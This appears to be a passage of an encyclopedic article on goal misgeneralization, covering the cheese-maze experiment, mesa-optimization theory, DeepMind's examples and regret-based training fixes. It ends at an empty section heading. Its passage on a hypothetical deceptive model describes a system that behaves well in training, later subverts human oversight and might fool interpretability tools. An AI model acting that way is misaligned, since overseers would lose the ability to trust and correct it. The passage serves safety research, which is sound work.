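# Goal misgeneralization and the maze-cheese experiment

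## What goal misgeneralization is and how a maze came to test it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system stays competent in a new kind of situation but pursues something other than what its designers trained it to pursue. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard example, a simulated mouse trained to find its way through computer-generated mazes that always had cheese in the top-right corner. In later mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still found its way around the walls, but it went to the top-right corner and ignored the cheese.

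The mouse learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and sometimes receives a number called the reward. The maze agent observes the picture on the screen, chooses which way to step, and gets a reward for reaching the cheese. Its policy, the function that turns each observation into the next action, is a neural network whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The training algorithm changes those numbers little by little to make moves that tended to lead to reward more likely. The designers express their intended objective, reaching the cheese, through the reward, and no one writes a goal into the network. The algorithm keeps whatever policy earns reward in the training mazes.

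Testing such a policy on new mazes with the cheese in its usual corner shows whether the mouse has learned to solve mazes in general or has only memorized some. It can't show what the mouse is heading for, because the cheese is always in the corner. To find that out, the designer has to test the policy out of distribution, in situations of a kind that training did not include, such as a maze with the cheese in the middle.

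The mouse might get stuck in a dead end there, or step about at random. That is capability misgeneralization, a loss of competence. Or it might walk efficiently to the wrong place, which is goal misgeneralization. Koch and colleagues define the latter using the reward function from training, R, which assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward under R in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different function, R′. They call R′ the agent's behavioral objective, meaning the goal an observer would infer from its behavior. For the mouse, R rewards reaching the cheese and R′ rewards reaching the corner. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, which earned full reward because it coincided with the intended objective in training, but the two differ elsewhere.

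Koch and colleagues focus on goal misgeneralization because of the harm it could do in a more powerful system. An incompetent agent causes accidents, such as a self-driving car failing to brake, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about states that are arbitrarily bad by the designers' standard. Their claim that incompetence does only bounded damage seems too strong, since some accidents are enormous. But greater skill should make capability misgeneralization rarer, while it makes goal misgeneralization more harmful.

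Goal misgeneralization and a badly written reward can produce identical behavior, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose the designers had noticed that the cheese was always in the corner and, for convenience, had programmed the reward for reaching the corner. Once the cheese moved, the mouse would still go to the empty corner and be rewarded there, because the reward itself was wrong. In the actual experiment the reward stayed with the cheese, so the mouse got nothing in the empty corner. The 2022 version of Koch and colleagues' paper distinguishes the two problems by how well the agent scores on the reward that trained it. An agent with a misspecified reward does something unintended but scores highly, while one whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly.

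Goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach a general skill, a proxy that tracks the reward during training, and a later situation in which proxy and reward diverge. Koch and colleagues point out that almost every real task calls for varied training and that complex environments contain many proxies. Much therefore depends on the algorithm's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

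### Optimizers inside trained networks

The maze experiment grew out of a theory about what might go on inside a trained network. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a trained model is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as plans or actions, for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. A chess program that examines possible moves and rates the resulting positions is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, and a human designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap is not an optimizer because it runs no search itself.

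The algorithm that trains a neural network counts as an optimizer, because it searches for settings of the network's adjustable numbers that earn more reward. The resulting network may follow a bundle of rules of thumb, or it may plan, predicting the outcomes of several courses of action and choosing among them by some standard represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that plans this way a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because it sits one level below the algorithm that produced it. They call its standard the mesa-objective. Programmers don't write this objective. Training produces it and selects it only for good performance during training. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger said that one of the paper's main distinctions is between the function that people train a model on and the objective that the model learns to follow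 internally.

Getting the system to do what its designers intend involves two separate tasks. Outer alignment means matching the reward to the designers' intentions, and misspecified rewards are failures of outer alignment. Inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the reward. To illustrate how inner alignment could fail, Hubinger and colleagues imagined a maze in which an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. If the agent were then put in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might keep seeking doors, seek red things instead, or fail to generalize at all.

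Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, and much of the later work on the cheese maze depends on that distinction. An observer can ascribe a behavioral objective to anything. For example, a bottle cap acts exactly as if it aimed to behave like a bottle cap, which is true but uninformative. A network has a mesa-objective only if it contains a search and an objective that guides the search. Behavior alone can't establish this, because it is a fact about the network's internal structure. A mouse that always ends up in the corner might be planning routes there or following a set of habits that lead there.

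### The green arrow

The paper appeared in June 2019. That September, Hubinger posted *Towards an empirical investigation of inner alignment* on the web forum LessWrong under the name evhub (2019). (The forum's archive dates the post to 23 September 2019, although the maze team's 2022 paper lists it under 2020.) The post proposed an experiment that would deliberately produce a failure of inner alignment. It would train an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning in an environment with many proxies for the reward, then test the agent where those proxies diverge.

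Hubinger's example was an agent that learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow marks the end. The test is a larger maze with the arrow somewhere other than the end. The agent may fail to navigate the larger maze, or it may reach the end as intended. It may also navigate well but go to the arrow, in which case its capabilities have generalized but its objective has not.

In Hubinger's maze, the designer wants the agent to reach the exit, and the arrow is the proxy. The cheese maze reverses these roles, so the object is the goal and the place is the proxy. An agent with a fixed preference for objects over places would fail Hubinger's test and pass the one with the cheese. The training data can't determine which goal is right, because the object and the place always coincide there, and any reward for reaching one is also a reward for reaching the other. One commenter on the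 evhub post had read the explanation and was still unsure whether the agent should go to the arrow or the exit in the larger maze. The network gets no explanation, and the mouse's trip to the corner is a failure only because the designers wanted it to reach the cheese, an intention that the training mazes never conveyed.

Hubinger saw an objection to this. If someone sets up two reward functions to be exactly equivalent in training, nobody should be very surprised when the agent generalizes according to the wrong one. Hubinger thought this was a good part of the problem, but wanted an environment natural enough to show that the failure does not depend on contrivance. The cheese maze is open to this objection because it has a single, perfect proxy. Koch and colleagues replied that the problem is hard because the true reward is impossible to tell from the proxy, and that realistic environments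 probably also contain proxies that track the reward in training and later stop doing so. That is a fair answer, but it rests on an expectation about realistic environments that experiments in a toy maze cannot test.

The proposal's second purpose was to learn what sorts of proxies networks tend to pick up. Hubinger guessed that they favor proxies that are easier to pursue and simpler to specify in terms of what the network observes. Hubinger also expected some failures to appear before others. For example, a robot rewarded for a clean room might acquire the goal of sweeping, which would clean the room as a side effect. Or it might acquire the goal of filling its dustpan and clean the room as a means to that, which requires looking ahead. Hubinger expected to see the sweeping kind first, in networks that already existed. The cheese maze resembles the sweeping case, since walking to the corner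 brings the mouse to the cheese as a side effect.

### Whether the failure needs an inner objective

Hubinger thought a network could fail in this way only if it was doing some sort of internal search, because otherwise it would have no objective that could fail to generalize. He was not confident whether common architectures would learn to search by default or would need changes first.

Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had drafted a similar proposal, which Hubinger mentioned in a footnote. In a reply to the post, Shah accepted the definition of the failure and the emphasis on proxies but rejected the requirement of search. A network can learn heuristics that are nothing like search but still let it remain skillful in new situations. One can still speak of the network's goal by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which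 means treating a system as having a goal when doing so helps predict its behavior.

Shah did not expect a catalogue of the proxies that networks favor to help people look into a network and find its objective, since a network that runs on heuristics need not contain one. Shah put more hope in looking for particular scenarios in which a model optimizes for the wrong thing. Shah also predicted that if only the arrow in the maze moved, a network with some memory would more likely than not keep its ability to navigate, whichever goal it then pursued. If the maze also grew, the network would more likely than not fail completely, depending on how the experimenters presented the maze to it.

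Shah had the better case on the definition. In a game where keys open chests and only the chests bring reward, a small network that does no search and heads for the nearest key will behave much like one that plans to gather as many keys as possible. Once keys are plentiful, both will waste time in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues' own leading example is humans, whom evolution selected for reproductive success but who pursue other things. The strict definition fits this example poorly too, because presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective function for the rest to maximize.

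Search may still matter to how a system behaves when circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a mesa-optimizer should then keep pursuing its mesa-objective, because it computes its actions from that objective, while a habit may simply break down. They concede in a footnote that they are assuming a link between search and coherent goals, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such goals.

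### From objective robustness to goal misgeneralization

Nobody ran the experiment until 2021, when AI Safety Camp, a program that forms teams for research projects, brought together Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey. Koch and Langosco had each proposed demonstrating the failure. Sharkey suggested using Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which a program can keep generating new levels. In one of them, a mouse looks for cheese placed at random in a maze. The team trained the mouse on a version with the cheese always in the top-right corner and tested it on the original game, where it failed. Hubinger and Shah advised on the project.

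In May 2021 the team published the result as a failure of "objective robustness", a term Hubinger had coined the year before. They followed Shah on the disputed point. Koch and colleagues call something an agent's behavioral objective if describing the agent as pursuing it helps predict what the agent does, and they do not assume that the network represents that objective. Their agents were standard networks trained with a standard algorithm, with nothing added to support search. The failure can therefore occur without anyone building a planner, but the result does not show whether the networks had learned to plan.

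A month later, jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) presented the work on LessWrong in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. They hoped it would illustrate this problem as CoastRunners had illustrated misspecified rewards. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, an agent was rewarded for scoring points, so it kept circling to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Shah commented that the experiments had "finally been run", and preferred a companion experiment with a coin in a platform game because the agent there so clearly kept its skill but not its objective.

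The name changed the following year. Shah had proposed the term "goal misgeneralization" and used it with colleagues at DeepMind in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which gave its own definition of the failure and examples from other kinds of system. The maze paper's team adopted the term in their final version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022 with Langosco now as first author. They wanted to prevent confusion with reward misspecification and avoid having two names for the same phenomenon. The final version also states that the work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. The team acknowledged that a misaligned mesa-optimizer and a misgeneralized goal might be equivalent under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, but they preferred a term that did not depend on any notion of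 optimization.

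## The cheese maze and its companion experiments

The maze team's final paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), describes four experiments with agents trained on Procgen games. The agents saw only the current screen image, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and had no memory of earlier images. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

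The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains two functions together. The actor is the policy, and it turns the image into a probability for each move. The critic uses the same image to estimate how much reward the agent will go on to collect. PPO makes moves more probable when they lead to more reward than the critic estimated, and less probable when they lead to less. It also limits how far one update can shift the policy. The actor and critic share a network that processes the image, and each adds its own final layers. The critic is used only during training, because the actor picks moves without the critic's estimate.

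### The corner and the cheese

In the Maze I experiment, the mouse kept going to the top-right corner after the cheese was moved to random squares. It still sometimes got the cheese, because these mazes have only one route between any two squares and the cheese could be on the way.

David Krueger, who joined the project after its first version, suggested gradually weakening the perfect proxy in Maze I. The team trained a series of agents with the cheese anywhere in a region at the top right, and enlarged the region from size 1 (the corner alone) to size 16. They then tested every agent on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the reward.

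The persistence makes some sense because heading for the top right brings the mouse close to the cheese in every training maze, and only the last few steps depend on exactly where the cheese is. But a mouse that went to the corner and stayed there would miss most of its reward once the region was large, so agents trained on larger regions must respond to the cheese in some way. It is therefore misleading to say that these agents ignore the cheese, though that is a fair description of the fixed-corner agent. Other researchers later studied one of the agents trained on a larger region in detail.

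### Color, shape and luck

In Maze II, the team removed location as a cue by training a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. They then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the only path to the gem ran through the line. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the mouse to seek lines rather than yellow things.

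The 89% is weak evidence that such networks prefer color to shape, because the mouse often could not see the red line and so could not have chosen it. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that shrinking the picture in the original test erased the line in about half of the sampled levels, but erased the gem in only about a fifth.

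They then built a five-by-five maze that always contained both objects, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Within each batch they changed only the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting values and the levels it trains on. Most of the first hundred agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

The reason seems to lie in how the network receives images, which arrive as three color channels, or grids of numbers for the red, green and blue light at each point. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel alone and earn full reward. When the agent must then choose between a green line and a yellow gem, it detects only the gem if it relies on the red channel, but both objects if it relies on the green channel, where the line looks the same as the training line did. Its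 apparent preference for shape comes from an arbitrary choice of channel. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the textured backgrounds with black and offered a red line against a green one, the agents with a preference split about evenly between the two.

An agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel carries information about the line. They expected no misgeneralization, but the agents split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

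The preference for color doesn't carry over to other mazes either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of various colors and shapes, some agents on one object and then another. They tested the agents on pairs of objects, including colors and shapes that none had seen in training. Shape tended to guide the agents more than color did. Agents trained on a second object also remained somewhat attracted to features of the first.

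The agents still chose consistently between objects. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and for about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training did not require this consistency, since each of these agents had only ever had one object to find per maze. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of objects, so their results can't show how much these preferences depend on the seed. Even so, an agent's behavioral objective can be consistent enough to measure when its designers could not have inferred it from the reward.

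### When the actor and the critic disagree

In Keys and Chests, the agent is rewarded for opening chests, and the proxy is collecting the keys needed to open them. The agent trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then played levels with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

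In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always against a wall at the right end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this much less common. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would, so it may not have been completely indifferent to coins.

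Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic's estimates over 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had shared that proxy, it would have stopped there or come back, but it went through the wall and kept moving right every time it got that far (n = 114).

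The actor's proxy was moving right and the critic's was reaching the wall. The two always agree in ordinary training levels, because the coin is at the wall and ends the game. The behavioral objective is the actor's proxy, since only the actor moves the agent. But a researcher who searched the network for what it assigns high value might find the critic's proxy and predict that the agent will stop at the wall. So it may be a mistake to look for a single goal in a trained network. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every state.

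The wall test also shows that a behavioral objective is provisional. Before the test, "move right" and "go to the wall" both fit the agent's behavior. Similarly, the mouse in Maze I might be heading for the corner itself or just going up and right wherever the walls allow, and moving the cheese does not show which.

### Agents and devices

In all these experiments, the team watched an agent and proposed an objective that fit its behavior. Krueger suggested a more formal test, borrowed from *Agents and Devices* by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), which turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. One can describe a system as a device, by listing its output for each input, or as an agent, by naming a function it optimizes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description given the system's behavior.

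Let τ be a trajectory, the record of one run. The definition compares two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over reward functions R. Each term multiplies the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ by η_agt(R), the weight given to R before seeing the behavior. The second sum does the same for devices d, which are fixed rules for turning observations into actions. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The same calculation ranks the policy's candidate behavioral objectives, because the probability of R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

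Laurent Orseau tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. The candidate goals were to reach a particular square or to reach the true goal wherever it was. The scores are negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower score means a better fit. For trajectories that went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, the agent description scored 14.1 and the device description 30. In natural logarithms, this favors the agent description by a factor of about eight million. For trajectories of an incapable policy, the scores were 72 and 69, slightly favoring the device description. The method classified both cases as the definition requires.

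However, these were easy cases because a script, not a trained network, generated the trajectories. It produced the misgeneralizing ones by taking the shortest path to the old location, and the incapable ones by moving at random for 50 steps unless the walk crossed a memorized path. The result also depends on which devices are considered. These devices reacted only to the square directly ahead, so they were weak alternatives to an agent that walks straight to a distant target.

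Langosco and colleagues concede that useful prior weights over objectives are generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments. For the trained mouse, the case for goal misgeneralization is based on observing its behavior and finding a plausible proxy.

The definition also leaves open how low "low reward" has to be. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that falling short of the best possible result need not be harmful. They count an agent's performance as detrimental only if it is worse than having no agent. By that standard the mouse in the empty corner does no harm, since there would be no reward without the mouse either.

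### Correcting the goal through training

The CoinRun result suggests remedying goal misgeneralization by training on some levels where pursuing the proxy doesn't earn the reward. Designers who know the proxy can add such levels on purpose, but otherwise the training data may contain only a few, by chance. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this second case in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

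Suppose that one training level in 1,000 distinguishes the two goals, and that a corner-seeking mouse loses a reward of 1 in that level and nothing in the others. Its average loss is 0.001. Training in practice never finds a perfect policy, and if it stops within a tolerance of, say, 0.01 of the best possible average reward, it can produce the corner-seeking mouse. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there. The mouse's worst-case regret is 1, a hundred times the tolerance.

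Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of each half of this. If the share of separating levels is no larger than the tolerance, then some policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly and fails once such levels become common. Ordinary training can therefore end in goal misgeneralization, though the theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. The second theorem shows that when training minimizes worst-case regret, any policy within the tolerance of the minimum is also within the tolerance of the best possible reward after deployment, whatever the mix of levels.

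In the second theorem, a policy that sees the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum therefore loses at most 0.01 on average in any mix of levels. The guarantee weakens when the policy sees only part of the level. It also assumes that training can reach the separating levels and that the reward is correct in them.

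To approximate this kind of training, a second program, called an adversary, keeps choosing levels where the current policy seems to have high regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, those are the levels with the cheese away from the corner, so the mouse trains on more of them. An adversary that chose levels for low reward instead would be useless. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the adversary filled most of its collection with mazes where walls sealed off the cheese. These mazes have zero regret because no policy can get any reward in them.

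Their main test was Cheese in the Corner, a simplified remake of Maze I on a 13-by-13 grid, with the corner now at the top left. They varied the share of training levels with randomly placed cheese from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on a fixed mix produced corner-seekers until the share reached about 10%, well above the 2% that had been enough in CoinRun. All the regret-based methods produced cheese-seekers at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest method combined an exact calculation of regret with an adversary called ACCEL, which makes small random changes to the levels it has collected. Its agents pursued the intended goal at every share tested above zero, in this maze and in two companion games.

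When no levels placed the cheese away from the corner, as in the original Maze I, these adversaries had none to find. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese succeeded even then. The designer does not need to know that the corner is a proxy, but does need a level generator that can put the cheese somewhere else.

The methods fell short of the theorem in other ways. Some trained policies still failed at particular cheese positions. Calculating exact regret also requires a program that can already solve every level, so the practical substitute treats the best score the agent has ever achieved in a level as the best possible score. This estimate failed in a remake of Keys and Chests. An agent rarely scores well by luck in a level with many keys and few chests, so the estimated regret was too low and the adversary passed over the levels that mattered. ACCEL with this estimate did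 worse in that environment than ordinary training.

Researchers are still improving estimates of regret. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) introduced an estimate that identifies challenging levels more reliably, and a method of generating levels that works better in large environments. They aimed to train agents that perform well in new levels generally, so it is unclear whether their estimate would also expose a proxy like the keys.

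## DeepMind's definition and its examples

Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization for agents that learn from rewards. Rohin Shah's team at DeepMind wanted a definition that covered any learning system, including language models. *Goal Misgeneralization* therefore starts with a learned function that turns inputs into outputs and a score for how well that function does on the training data. For the mouse, the function is the policy and the score is the reward.

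Two versions of a network with different parameters can score equally well in training but behave differently at test. Which one training produces depends on inductive biases and chance. This is true of any failure to generalize, so Shah's team defined two further terms to single out failures of goals. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if people can tune it to do the task well there in little time compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning might mean a little extra training or, for a language model, a better prompt. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without any tuning.

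A train goal is one that fits the model's behavior during training, and a test goal is one that fits its behavior during testing. In the original mazes, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner are both train goals. Once the cheese moves, only reaching the corner is a test goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model can achieve the intended goal in the test setting, but its behavior there fits some other goal instead.

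In keeping with Shah's 2019 reply to Hubinger, the definition does not require the network to represent a goal anywhere inside it.

### Whether the mouse could have gone to the cheese

The agents-and-devices definition doesn't require that the agent could have pursued the intended goal. A mouse that can't recognize cheese could therefore meet that definition, but it would meet DeepMind's only if a little tuning could teach it to find the cheese.

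Langosco and colleagues tested the corner-seeking mouse without further training. The mouse could already find its way through unfamiliar mazes, which is most of the skill it needed to reach the cheese. But a mouse that always heads for the corner doesn't need to detect cheese, so tuning might have to teach it to.

The closest evidence comes from Brown and Young, who changed the rewarded object partway through training. Their agents' performance often dropped, then recovered rapidly. Some agents showed no drop, because the new object shared a feature that already attracted them. But all of these agents had always found their goals by appearance, whereas the mouse would have to switch from a place to an object. The mouse could probably do this faster than a new network could learn the whole task, but the definition sets no threshold for "quickly".

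DeepMind's definition is harder to apply to mixed behavior. In some mazes, the mouse's goal can't be determined from its behavior because the cheese lies on the only route to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels non-distinguishing, since every ideal way of pursuing the proxy also achieves the true goal. Suppose that in the remaining mazes a mouse goes to the cheese half the time and to the corner half the time, roughly like the agent whose internals later researchers studied. It does neither task well, so its behavior isn't consistent with either goal. By DeepMind's definition this is not a clear case of goal misgeneralization, even though the mouse never gets lost.

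With enough exceptions, some goal will fit any behavior, so an observer could still find one that fits the mouse's, such as "go to the corner unless the cheese is close". The agents-and-devices calculation works better in one respect, because it evaluates every candidate reward function separately for each run. A run to the cheese and a run to the corner can both look goal-directed, and the mouse counts as an agent without having a single behavioral objective.

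### Following the wrong leader

DeepMind's most striking example came from a project with another purpose. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained an agent to learn a route by watching another player. In a simulated 3D landscape, the agent must visit colored spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains 1 point of reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. Nobody tells it the order, and with five spheres a random guess at the order is right one time in 12.

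In training, a scripted bot visited the spheres in the correct order, but disappeared for part of the time. The agent learned to follow the bot, remember the route and repeat it alone. In 1,000 trials, every circuit the agent completed went in the direction the bot had shown.

Shah's team then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing points. It did far worse than a policy that acts at random, according to the project page for *Goal Misgeneralization*. The agent receives its rewards as part of its input, so it had the information to notice the problem. Ideally, it would have followed the anti-expert at first, then tried other orders once the penalties began. For contrast, the team also flipped the agent's view vertically, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is an example of capability misgeneralization.

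*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent's goal as following the other player. This doesn't quite fit all the evidence, because when a bot demonstrated a wrong route and then vanished, the agent kept repeating that route with nobody to follow. A goal of reproducing the demonstrated route fits both results. Bhoopchand and colleagues found the failure unsurprising because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. They suggested also training it with unreliable experts and with experts whose objectives differ from its own, so that it learns when to copy.

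The capability requirement is hard to check here. The agent could reach the spheres, but it couldn't solve the task without a bot present. In a simpler world with four spheres, another agent first learned to follow, then eventually learned to work out the order by trial and error. So training can produce the missing skill, but it isn't clear that quick tuning could.

Bhoopchand and colleagues did not intend the failure, but they did encourage the agent to imitate. They gave the network an extra training signal for predicting the expert bot's position, and agents trained without it failed to learn the task. In the trained network, they found one neuron that indicated whether the expert was present and another that was active while the agent was inside a sphere, correct or not. The network therefore tracked information relevant to the task, but neither neuron amounts to a goal of copying the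 expert.

### Useless shields and redundant questions

Shah's team designed Monster Gridworld to produce the failure. An agent on a grid gains reward for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters attack it. It can also pick up shields, which give no reward. When a monster attacks an agent with a shield, the attack destroys both the monster and the shield.

The team trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable, then tested it on 200-step episodes. Later in the test episodes, the monsters were gone and only apples mattered, but the agent kept collecting shields. Agents trained on longer episodes, which had more experience of grids without monsters, shifted toward apples. It is easy to accept that the agent met the capability requirement, because it also collected apples and needed only to stop going after shields.

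The team had to adjust the environment to get this result. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a follow-up post written partly from memory, the team recalled making the monsters faster because early agents just ran away from them. Other early agents moved almost at random, perhaps because the apples and shields were too close together for planning to help. Monster Gridworld shows that short training episodes can lead an agent to keep pursuing a means to its goal after it stops helping, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

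In Tree Gridworld, an agent that never stops learning gets reward for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few remain. As it becomes skilled, it chops as fast as it can and wipes out the trees, although chopping sustainably would earn more reward. The trees eventually return and the agent recovers, but if they could not grow back, later learning would come too late. Continual learning doesn't remove the problem of goal misgeneralization, because the agent's past experience serves as its training and each new situation as a test.

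Gopher, a DeepMind language model, misgeneralized from its prompt. The prompt contained ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the model first had to request the values of two unknowns. It also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still generated at least one question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

The team classed InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, as only a possible case of goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trained it on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it would give detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. That looks like competent pursuit of the wrong goal. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so such answers may have earned high scores, which would make this a case of misspecified reward. InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters would have disagreed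 about how to score them. The follow-up post suggests asking what the raters would have done if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred the refusal, the goal misgeneralized. Such hypothetical questions will become harder to answer as systems and their training data grow more complicated.

### Why the DeepMind team wanted to look inside

*Goal Misgeneralization* suggests training on more varied data, keeping systems uncertain between the goals that fit their training, and improving inductive biases. Shah's team worried about a system whose designers might be unable to create training situations that separate the intended goal from its proxies.

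Shah and colleagues compare two hypothetical advanced systems. The intended model does what its designers want. The deceptive model has some other goal, but is smart enough to know that its designers will penalize it for acting on that goal. Both behave well in training, so even rewarding only intended behavior could produce either one. The deceptive model would later try to subvert human oversight.

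The regret-based training described earlier would not solve this, because it has to reach situations where the two goals lead to different behavior. A deceptive model would act differently only when it expected no correction, and training may be unable to simulate that convincingly.

The DeepMind team therefore proposed examining the reasons for a model's behavior as well as the behavior. One approach is interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, which might let developers select models that act well for good reasons. Another is recursive evaluation, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. The team warned that a deceptive model might also deceive the interpretability tools. This is much less worrying for a small maze network, which has no apparent way to detect that anyone is examining it.

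### Predicting goals from training

The DeepMind examples can't show how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice, because the team chose examples that showed the failure and dropped many others that didn't work. Shah and colleagues called for research on that likelihood. In May 2026, Brown and Young studied the related question of whether an agent's training history predicts the goals it will pursue out of distribution.

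Brown and Young trained each agent on one or two objects in 8-by-8 mazes, for 3 million steps per object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Besides the general influence of shape, Brown and Young found that crosses had the most effect on the agents' later choices and black, the color of the maze walls, had the least. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agents came to prefer that feature more strongly and learned less about the second object's other feature. Reversing the order of two such objects could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

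Brown and Young built a model, called latent policy gradients, that reproduces these effects by simulating training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million. It gives each object a value v, calculated from its color and shape. If the object is alone in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is

P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Simulated training raises the value of the rewarded object until it reaches a fixed target. If the target is 1, all values start at zero, and every feature is equally easy to learn, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross then starts at 0.5 because it is red, so training on it adds only 0.5, split equally between its two features. Red ends at 0.75 and cross at 0.25, while diamond stays at 0.5. If the agent had trained on the red cross first, cross would have ended at 0.5 and diamond at 0.25. The full model allows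 some features to be easier to learn than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another.

Brown and Young fitted a single model with 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some that had trained with an unrewarded object in the maze. In 88% of cases, excluding near-ties, the model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often. Accuracy was 79% when they excluded runs in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training was 77% accurate on the first measure, so earlier training matters.

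These percentages come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but the model also did well on new ones. They measured its error as the divergence between predicted and observed choices. The error was 0.151 on the agents used for fitting and 0.153 on held-out training histories, compared with 0.368 for uniform guessing. When they fitted the model only to agents trained on one object, its error on agents trained on two was 0.185, about half that of guessing. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well as the full model, so order explains little of the overall variation.

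The study does not measure how often goals misgeneralize. Many of its tests have no right answer, since training on a red cross doesn't establish whether an agent should prefer a green circle or a blue ring. The study shows that goals can generalize in fairly predictable ways, at least for one kind of network in simple mazes. But the predictions depended on first measuring the preferences of many similar agents, which would take a lot of computation for a large system. Brown and Young fitted their ten numbers to the agents' choices and did not look for anything corresponding to them inside the networks.

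## Looking for the goals inside the maze network

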